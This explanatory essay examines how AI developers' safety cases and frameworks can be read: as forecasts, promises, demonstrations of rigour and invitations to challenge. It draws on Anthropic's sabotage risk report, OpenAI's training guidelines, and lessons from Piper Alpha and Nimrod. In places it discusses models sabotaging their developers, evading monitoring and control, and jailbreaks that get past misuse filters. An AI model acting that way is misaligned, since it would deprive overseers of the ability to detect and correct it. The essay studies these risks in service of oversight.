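The record also doesn't help much in choosing between more plausible figures. The chance of 30 clean releases, meaning releases without a catastrophe, is 97 per cent if the risk per release is 1 in 1,000 and 74 per cent if it is 1 in 100. A reader who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now be only 57 per cent confident in the lower one. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 from the record alone would take about 3,000 clean releases. Even this estimate is generous to the developer, because it treats all releases as alike, when new models are usually more capable than earlier ones. A single catastrophe in the first 30 releases would be strong evidence against the developer's claim,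 but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

A reader can score the smaller predictions that support the top claim. Larkfield might predict that outside testers will need at least 40 hours to get past L3's filters, or that its monitoring will catch nine out of ten planted attempts. Within months there would be enough results to check such a prediction. Under the forecast reading, a developer fails if its checkable predictions are repeatedly too optimistic or if it makes no checkable predictions.

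Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse the companies of the second failure in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series, but the views are their own. They reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the companies provided for estimating the probability of its risks, or stated how much risk it would accept once its safeguards were in place.

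Collman and colleagues' main complaint is about dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer has to manage the dangers it can identify, get better at identifying others, and guard against those it can't yet identify. Collman and colleagues found that most of the companies attempted the first task and largely ignored the last. Anthropic, for example, undertook to make a compelling case that no danger it was not testing for posed a substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that leaving it out would have been justified by an estimate putting the risk below some figure, but not by a lack of understanding.

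This is a strong criticism of the frameworks at the time, but at least three of the five companies have since issued new versions, and Anthropic now requires risk estimates in its Risk Reports. Researchers still disagree about whether numbers help. Goemans and colleagues avoided them in their template, whereas Collman and colleagues want companies to publish even a guess and keep updating it. Nobody can score such a guess against the record, so its main use would be to show readers what the company believes and let them ask how it reached that view.

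### Promises

A framework reads more naturally as a promise than as a forecast. Its core is a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the company will add safeguards or hold back. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can agree on such a rule because it requires little until the condition is met. The company also makes the decision before it has a finished product waiting for release. Anyone who knows the facts can check whether the company kept its promise.

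A company that promises to act under a certain condition breaks the promise if the condition is met and it does not act. But it can also word the promise so loosely that nothing would break it. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As long as OpenAI decides what is sufficient, outsiders will struggle to prove a breach.

A harder problem is that the company can rewrite the promise by raising the threshold, weakening the safeguard or dropping the duty to stop. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's original policy committed it to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and that a later version left this out. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Miranda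 Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority in their own guidelines just as AI systems seemed to be approaching those risks.

Outsiders lose the ability to plan around the promise. A rival considering restraint cannot count on the company to show restraint too, and an investor cannot tell whether a threshold will delay a product. The promise still has some force, because falling short of a published standard is embarrassing and employees may object, but it is closer to a statement of what the company now intends.

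Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote their first thresholds by guessing at models that did not yet exist, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company will update it as its processes and the law change. A reader should look at the timing and direction of a change. A company loses little trust by tightening a rule, or by changing one long before any model is near the threshold. Loosening a rule just as a model is about to cross the threshold comes close to breaking a promise.

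It is sometimes hard to tell at first whether a revision tightens or loosens a framework. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A rewrite is most suspicious at that point, but OpenAI also said it was applying tougher safeguards than before.

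One remedy is for someone other than the company to write the rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common industry standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability threshold. The company argued that shared standards would keep developers from losing ground to competitors by taking more precautions, but it did not explain how to enforce them.

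The trigger would also be hard to check. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. If only the company can measure the trigger, it has a good deal of freedom to decide whether the trigger has been met, even if the wording of the promise never changes.

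### Proofs of rigour

On the day of a decision, readers can assess the company's reasoning, but nobody knows yet whether its forecast will come true or whether it will keep its word. *Safety cases for frontier AI* starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of argument on the developer. If Larkfield had tested nothing, it would have no case for releasing L3. Under a presumption in favour of release, it could go ahead, because a critic would have no evidence that L3 was dangerous.

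A reader who treats the document as a proof of rigour checks its reasoning as well as its conclusion. The developer fails if a step does not follow or the document omits a serious hazard, even if the model never hurts anyone. The developer also fails if no test result could have changed the conclusion, because the tests then gave it no support.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) is a developer's account of writing a safety case. Anthropic spent about six months on a 60-page report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. The team had expected to make three largely separate arguments, from inability, trustworthiness and control, but none was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do a fair amount of harm. The team could not rule out rare lapses in its behaviour, and no frontier developer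 had all the monitoring that the control argument needed.

The team instead listed nine routes by which sabotage could lead to disaster, and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that the risk from each was low. Most of the work was gathering facts. The team consulted hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. It also found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that was relevant to two or three of the nine routes.

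Finding that problem was useful whether or not the report's conclusion is right. But the report came out months after the model, too late to inform the decision to release it. A long, orderly document can also impress readers who can't follow the technical steps, and they will need someone else to test it.

### Invitations to challenge

The people who write a safety case are badly placed to see its flaws. If they write down their assumptions, someone who knows more about a particular assumption can challenge it directly. Feakins calls safety cases "structured, defensible arguments", and it is hard to know whether an argument is defensible until someone has had a fair chance to attack it. On this reading, the developer succeeds when a critic finds a flaw and the developer acts on it. It fails if critics never had a real chance of finding the flaw, or if it could ignore them when they did.

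A challenge therefore requires access to the evidence and a duty to reply. Anthropic partly met these requirements with its sabotage report. A separate internal team with the same information wrote a critique. METR, the outside research organisation, read a longer, unredacted version and could ask many parts of the company for more information. Both disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. Bowman found the outside review difficult to arrange, partly because it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for.

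OpenAI signed more ambitious agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against the company and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

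OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused, and explain how a gap limits its conclusions. Readers will therefore have a fair idea of what is missing, which they would not get from a general invitation to comment. For the reports to work fully as a challenge, OpenAI would also have to answer them in public. The commentator welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

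### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

All four readings can be tried on OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026. They cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the "aspirational north star" of the guidelines. As The Indian Express noted, the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

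卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case has to explain how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the company will contain the model, and how monitors will catch what gets through. Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Next, the case goes to the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

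The guidelines offer very little as a forecast, because they concern how to assess risk and don't predict anything about a particular model. They are also weak as a promise. "Should be required" leaves open who would require it and from when, and OpenAI expected the practices to evolve, so someone who accused the company of breaking them in October would have had little to cite. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November are a firmer commitment, which someone with access could check. The company acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

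The guidelines are strongest as a demonstration of rigour. The training team has to answer the dissent, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward fact, and a veto means that a bad argument can have consequences. The vetoes add more protection if the three managers think differently. Suppose each would notice half of the fatal flaws in safety cases. If they notice flaws independently, at least one manager will notice about 88 per cent of them (1 − 0.5³). If they all rely on the same briefing, the figure could be as low as 50 per cent.

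This supports thezvi's suggestion, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that board members and technical staff should also have vetoes, since people elsewhere in the company are more likely to notice different things. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI's guidelines invite challenge more effectively from inside the company than from outside. A dissenter inside OpenAI has a right to an answer. The company also asked for feedback from the community, but the public could comment only on the guidelines, and finding a flaw in a safety case requires seeing the case itself. OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to verify the cases. Other outsiders would have to wait for the findings that OpenAI wants to publish after serious incidents.

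### Does arguing for safety distort the inquiry?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that writing a safety case may itself do harm. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he warns of "bad epistemic effects" on researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe, meaning that they would become worse at finding out whether it is. He thinks the problem is more serious because a company would very likely go ahead even if it could not make a good case. The researchers would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

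Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides. The reports would cover incidents, interviews with employees and whether the company had followed its own commitments, but would not have to reach a specific conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review each report and comment on anything the company had removed. The company could respond before publication.

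He raises the main counterargument himself. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. The same lack of evidence sounds like a reason to stop when it is reported as "the company cannot show that this is safe", but like a reason to carry on when it is reported as "there is no compelling evidence of danger". If critics ask only for a report on the risks, they might give up the demand that a developer justify going ahead.

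Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers. But he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not prompt strong action. His objection therefore depends heavily on a prediction about politics. If a regulator could refuse permission whenever a case was poor, companies would have more reason to write good ones. They might also feel more pressure to look good, so the regulator would still need its own way of finding unfavourable evidence. Greenblatt would let developers include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, so the practical disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

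Anthropic's experience partly answers the worry about distortion. The team set out to argue that the risk was low, but while doing so it abandoned its planned argument and found a weakness nobody had been tracking. (It called the result a "risk report" only because "safety case" implies, in other industries, a level of rigour that AI safety has not reached.) However, this is one company's account of its own work, and its conclusion suited the company. Nobody knows what the same people would have found if asked to show that the model was dangerous, which is roughly the task of OpenAI's dissenter.

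Other specialists are divided. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the diamond-thief comparison, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him take seriously faults that are too rare for tests to reveal. Even so, he prefers risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, which makes it harder to win political support for them. Another specialist, who asked not to be named, thinks that developers want to deploy systems that may be unsafe and should therefore have to argue that those systems are safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, believes that safety researchers spend far too much effort on situations where there is political will for costly precautions.

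They are also cautious about what developers can achieve. Clymer thought that companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse, but that they would not be able to do so against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. Greenblatt gave companies a less than 20 per cent chance of making high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts, if they built it within four years. These are the judgements of a few people, so counting how many hold each view would not settle much, but an experiment might. Researchers could plant faults in a model and its safeguards, ask one team to argue that the system was safe and another to report on its risks, and see which team found more of the faults.

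### Where the readings conflict

The readings are partly compatible. A forecast that nobody can score has to rest on good reasoning, and outside criticism can improve that reasoning. Many forecasts also depend on promises. Larkfield's prediction that novices will get no substantial help from L3 holds only while the company keeps its monitoring running. If Larkfield can drop the monitoring at any time, the reader does not know how long the prediction will hold.

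It is harder for one document to be both a promise and an invitation to challenge, because people who rely on a promise want it to stay the same, while the right answer to a critic is often to change the document. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by fixing the thresholds and duties in its framework and leaving the argument in its safety case open to revision. It therefore makes sense to read a framework mainly as a promise and a safety case mainly as an argument for others to test.

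The same event can count against a document as a forecast and in its favour as an invitation to challenge. When the red team got past L3's filters, Larkfield's prediction failed, but its invitation to challenge succeeded. Readers who mark Larkfield down for this give it a reason to hire a gentler red team next time. So do investors who sell whenever a company admits a weakness, and regulators who treat every admission as an offence. They would do better to count a weakness against the developer when it knew and kept quiet, when outsiders found what its own tests should have found, or when it left the problem unfixed.

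## How do they differ from other planning documents?

Larkfield relies on monitoring across conversations in its safety case for L3, but the same monitoring would appear in many of the company's other documents. In the business plan, it is a cost that sales have to cover. In the research roadmap, the safety team aims to extend it to images by June. In the emergency plan, it alerts the staff on duty. Larkfield's lawyers would cite it in a compliance statement to show that the company meets a legal duty, and in a prospectus they would warn buyers of the shares that it might fail. These statements can all be true at once, but disputing each one would require different evidence, and disproving it would have different consequences.

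| Document | What the company asserts | Who must justify it | What would show it wrong | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | This system is safe enough for this use | The developer, before the decision | A serious defeater that the developer cannot answer, or the harm itself | The developer repairs the case, or restricts or withdraws the system |
| Safety framework | What the company will do about severe risks at set levels | The executives and directors who adopt it | The company meets a condition and does not act | Loss of trust, and penalties only where a law applies |
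| Business plan or financial guidance | What the company expects to earn and spend | Managers, to directors and investors | The accounts for the period | A lower share price, and lawsuits if managers misled investors |
| Research roadmap | What a team hopes to achieve, and by when | Research leaders, when they ask for resources | The date passes without the result | Usually a new date or a new goal |
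| Emergency plan | What staff will do in an emergency, and that they are able to do it | The operator, to any authority that approves the plan | A drill or a real emergency | More harm than the plan allowed for |
| Compliance statement | The company meets particular legal duties | The company, to the regulator | An audit or investigation that finds a breach | Orders to correct the breach, or fines |
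| Prospectus's list of risks | What could damage the business and its shares | The company and its directors, to buyers of the shares | A material risk that the company left out or played down | Claims by investors, or action by the securities regulator |

Investors can check financial guidance against published accounts every few months and learn how far to trust the managers who gave it. The same check doesn't work for a developer's claim that a catastrophe is unlikely, because a run of releases without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Confidence in that claim therefore has to come from the argument in the safety case rather than from a track record.

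Lawyers drafting a prospectus tend to list many risks, because leaving out an important one can be expensive and including one that never materialises costs little. The team writing a safety case has nearly the opposite incentive, since it usually wants approval for its system and so has a reason to leave doubts out. A reader with both documents can look for dangers that the company warns investors about but does not address in its safety case.

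A company can meet every legal duty and still run a dangerous system if lawmakers did not foresee the danger. Its safety case has to address that danger whether or not a rule mentions it. An emergency plan assumes that something has already gone wrong, but developers also use such plans as evidence of safety. In the cyber template, the argument that unknown kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk relies partly on a procedure for taking the model offline. If staff couldn't carry out that procedure, the safety case would be weaker.

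### Anthropic's aims, rules and findings

Anthropic keeps its aims, rules and findings in different documents. The aims are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic (2026) sets dated goals for security, safeguards and policy and warns that they are "subject to change". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", though Anthropic also promises there to grade its progress openly. It publishes the goals partly to put pressure on itself. Many need cooperation between departments with other priorities, and Anthropic hopes that a public date will act as a "forcing function".

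The Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Outsiders can check the publication dates, and employees can report a suspected breach anonymously.

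In the risk reports, Anthropic states findings, such as "Threat modeling is sufficient", which someone with access to the evidence can dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "understates the level of acceleration" in the company's research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A critic of the roadmap, by contrast, could complain only that a goal was too modest or that Anthropic had missed it.

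A sentence's verb is a rough guide to its status. Findings tend to use "is", rules "will" and goals "aim". But Anthropic worded one roadmap goal as "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", while stating only "moderate confidence" that it could do so. Its policy also lists another roadmap goal under the words "We will", in a column that a footnote describes as a summary of "commitments". That goal is an "eyes on everything" state, meaning complete records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. Readers have to find the sentence that sets the status of the goals and apply it to each one, which Anthropic has made harder than necessary.

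Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal and records its outcome. The company completed the jailbreak goal almost three months early. It built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared the results with those of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic both designed and graded this test, though it plans to publish more detail.

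Other goals did not go as planned. One was to study how the company would work under extreme security. Ten days before the first stage was due in May, Anthropic postponed it to the end of September to put the resources into other security work. Another goal, due on 1 October, concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had done much of what it intended, but had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than planned. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

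Anthropic recorded the goal on the Constitution as "retired", although it had missed part of it. Anthropic can abandon a goal without breaking its policy, but every risk report has to cover changes to the roadmap and any failure to meet its goals. One of the current goals is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one, by 15 January 2027.

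### OpenAI's practice and its legal account

OpenAI keeps its own rules and its account of how it obeys the law in separate documents. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework "to meet the baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework defines OpenAI's "own approach" to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's legal framework and its internal Preparedness Framework cover different dangers. The legal framework includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a comparison of developers' safety documents in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026). An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet only the legal threshold. The legal framework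 also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework might conclude that OpenAI no longer assessed this danger. The legal framework describes OpenAI's approach to it as still "exploratory", but a reader who relied on that document alone might miss stricter internal practices in other areas.

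The two frameworks also change for different reasons. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the legal framework, and the company must publish material changes and its justification for them within 30 days. A revision of the legal framework may reflect only a change in the law, so a revision of the Preparedness Framework is better evidence of what OpenAI now thinks about risk.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to recording, for each model, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This may be the most useful commitment for a regulator. The resulting record is close to a safety case with some of its defeaters written down in advance. A regulator who wants to know whether a particular model is safe should ask for this record, because the framework can only show that OpenAI has a process for producing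 one.

### Plans that mainly reassure

A document's wording shows what kind of claim the company is making, but not whether anyone uses the document. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had experience of handling, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Organisations presented these plans as promises they could keep, but the plans had little basis in fact or experience and served mainly to convince other people that experts had the danger under control.

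Oil companies, for example, promised that they could collect 10 million gallons of oil spilled at sea. Clarke examined the clean-up plans written for Prince William Sound in Alaska before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, and found the accepted strategies unrealistic. Guillén (2001) points out in a review of Clarke's book that the industry knew how to build and run enormous tankers, but its methods for cleaning up oil spills were still primitive.

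Clarke's main nuclear example is the plan to evacuate Long Island, a crowded part of New York State, after an accident at a nuclear power plant. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if they all cooperate, and emergency workers might leave their posts to look after their own families. The US Postal Service even planned to deliver mail after a nuclear war, though members of Congress questioned whether enough people would survive to write letters.

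Guillén thinks the book's key contribution is its explanation of how such plans become believable. Planners treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies had plenty of experience with storms, so they adapted their storm plans to reactor accidents. This made an unknown danger look like an ordinary, acceptable risk. The planners need not have been dishonest. Regulators, courts, local governments and protesters all press an organisation for answers, and they can rarely accept "nobody knows how to do this".

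BP's plans for the Gulf of Mexico look like a later example. After the company's well blew out in April 2010, AP found that BP's 582-page regional plan, dated 2009, listed a professor who had died in 2005 as an expert and walruses as local wildlife. BP had also claimed that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. That is eight or nine times the rate at which oil actually escaped, according to figures from the journalist J. K. Bourne in a passage reproduced by UNB Libraries. Bourne adds that other companies' plans contained similar mistakes because the companies had copied text from older plans for the Arctic. A rehearsal of BP's plan would probably have revealed that the professor was dead, because someone would have tried to call the listed experts.

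AI developers also base their plans for unprecedented events on familiar ones. Under OpenAI's response plan for AI safety incidents, staff detect a problem, judge its severity, contain it and look for the cause, much as companies handle ordinary computer break-ins. But OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect" whether it is evading human control. Employees or outsiders might still notice, but in the worst case nobody would, and the response would never start. OpenAI does call most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which is more candid than BP was with its figure for oil recovery. A regulator should still ask which parts of the response would work against such a model.

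### What planning can still achieve

Planning can be valuable even when the plan fails. People who have worked through an emergency on paper know whom to call and what equipment they lack, and they can improvise better when events depart from the plan. Clarke does not deny this, and Guillén notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage.

Developers have benefited in similar ways. Work on Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, uncovered a file-permissions problem. While working on the security study that it postponed, Anthropic came to doubt that fully isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, which is useful to know before an emergency requires them. A related project to verify where the models' outputs came from found a rare and harmless fault in the company's systems.

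However, a plan may also do harm. Guillén finds Clarke undecided on whether fantasy documents make no difference or increase the danger by making organisations less watchful and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects they increase it. This is compatible with the case for planning, since the people who do the planning learn from it, while people who only read the plan may just feel reassured. Regulators and investors usually only read it, so they need a way to tell whether it affects what the company does.

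### Signs of a working document

A plan can change what happens only if somebody has the authority to act, can recognise when to act, and has the means to do so and enough practice using them. If the plan works, the company's past decisions should show its effects. Readers can look for evidence of each of these.

Anthropic and OpenAI do reasonably well at naming who decides. A job title is enough if a reader can find out who holds the job. Anthropic names two such jobs, while OpenAI refers more loosely to its leadership.

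The conditions for action are weaker. Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Outsiders cannot observe most of this, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information itself. Such a condition will probably not stop training runs often.

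Budgets are even harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but that phrase does not specify how many people or how much computing power the safety work will get. A regulator could ask for the figures and ask what happens to them when a product is late.

Drills are the simplest way to expose an unrealistic plan. In a drill of sorts for Anthropic's security study, staff ran real workloads in prototype secure environments to measure how much productivity they would lose. They did not examine physical security as closely. OpenAI's published description of its incident plan does not mention drills. Any developer that relies on an emergency shutdown in a safety case could practise the shutdown and publish how long it took.

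The most persuasive sign is a decision the company would have made differently without the document. In its post on version 3 of its policy, Anthropic credits the earlier versions with encouraging stronger safeguards, and it reports that it activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of measures against misuse and theft, for relevant models in May 2025. That is a real change, though the company might have made some of it anyway. The best record would show what managers intended before they consulted the policy and what they did afterwards. The reverse happened when the security study was postponed, because the document was changed to fit a decision.

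Not every document needs all five signs. A research roadmap can serve its purpose without drills, and a compliance statement doesn't need a budget. The signs matter most when someone is relying on the document for protection.

### Taking one kind of document for another

Suppose a regulator allows Larkfield to let L3 start answering questions about photographs in July, because the company's roadmap includes a plan to extend its misuse monitoring to images by June. Larkfield then moves the engineers to a more urgent problem and postpones the extension to December. L3 is now answering questions about photographs with nobody watching for misuse, and the regulator has no ground for complaint, because the roadmap stated only an aim. The regulator should have made the monitoring a condition of the permission.

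Readers who correctly distinguish a commitment from an aim can still misjudge how long the commitment will last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic was free to rewrite it. Under version 3, in February 2026, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, though he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance.

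The new version of Anthropic's policy still commits the company to publish risk reports on a schedule and to have its board approve any change to the policy. Zvi goes a little too far when he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in a companion post, and he counts the reports among the "soft" commitments that matter most. Anyone who treats these rules as mere intentions gives up the chance to hold the company to them. But Zvi is right that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, so a reader who needs a lasting duty should look for a law or a contract.

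If Anthropic has only moderate confidence in its goals, it should be expected to miss some of them, so it is also a mistake to treat every miss as a broken promise. A company that met every goal on its roadmap probably set goals that were too easy.

Two documents can also seem to contradict each other because they are about different things. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a system card that its new model did not meet the threshold for accelerated AI research. A day later, it stated in a prospectus amendment that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the amendment concerned the progress Anthropic expected.

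## What did older industries learn about reading safety cases?

British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades, and two accidents have most shaped how they read them. A public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire recommended safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. After a Royal Air Force aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, a second inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the hazard that destroyed it.

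### Piper Alpha and the burden of argument

The destruction of Piper Alpha, a major oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry. His report of 12 November 1990 made 106 recommendations (Barrell, 1992), which the government accepted in full (Hansard, 1996).

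Until then, offshore rules had been largely prescriptive, specifying what operators had to have and do. According to the trade magazine *Offshore Engineer*, the weakness of such rules is that an operator can comply with the letter of them without asking what could go wrong on its own platform. Cullen recommended goal-setting regulation instead, in which the rules state the outcome and the operator shows in a safety case how it will achieve it. Baily (1996) explains in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that Cullen wanted the operator to submit a safety case for each installation, and the regulator to accept it, before operations began.

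This moved the burden of argument from the regulator to the operator. Under prescriptive rules, an inspector who suspected a danger had to find a breach of the rules. Under the new system, the regulator had reason to withhold acceptance if the operator could not account for a hazard.

The usual goal in British safety law is to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve on an offshore platform costs £200,000 and would halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over the platform's remaining 20 years, the valve would prevent 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. The valve would fail an ordinary comparison of costs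 and benefits, but a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the operator should probably fit it.

Each number in that calculation is open to argument, and the operator supplies most of them. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, accuses the industry of using goal-setting to win wide discretion while resisting specific targets as old-fashioned. A careful operator can use this flexibility to design better protection, but a careless one can use it to spend less. Goal-setting therefore needs a regulator that can recognise a bad argument and is willing to reject it.

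### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in October 1969, caught fire over Helmand Province after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave put the temperature of such pipes at 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. The danger had built up over twenty years. Engineers fitted the original pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.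 Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began earlier, in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

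BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. So the people writing the safety case had identified the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 but hadn't assessed it properly.

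Several people could still have caught the omission. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

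The extra reviewers added almost no protection, because each relied on work that the others had not done. Nobody consulted the people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, although they would have known about the fuel leaks. Staff there had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which left people little reason to look for hazards. The MOD was also going through repeated reorganisations, and its logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years.

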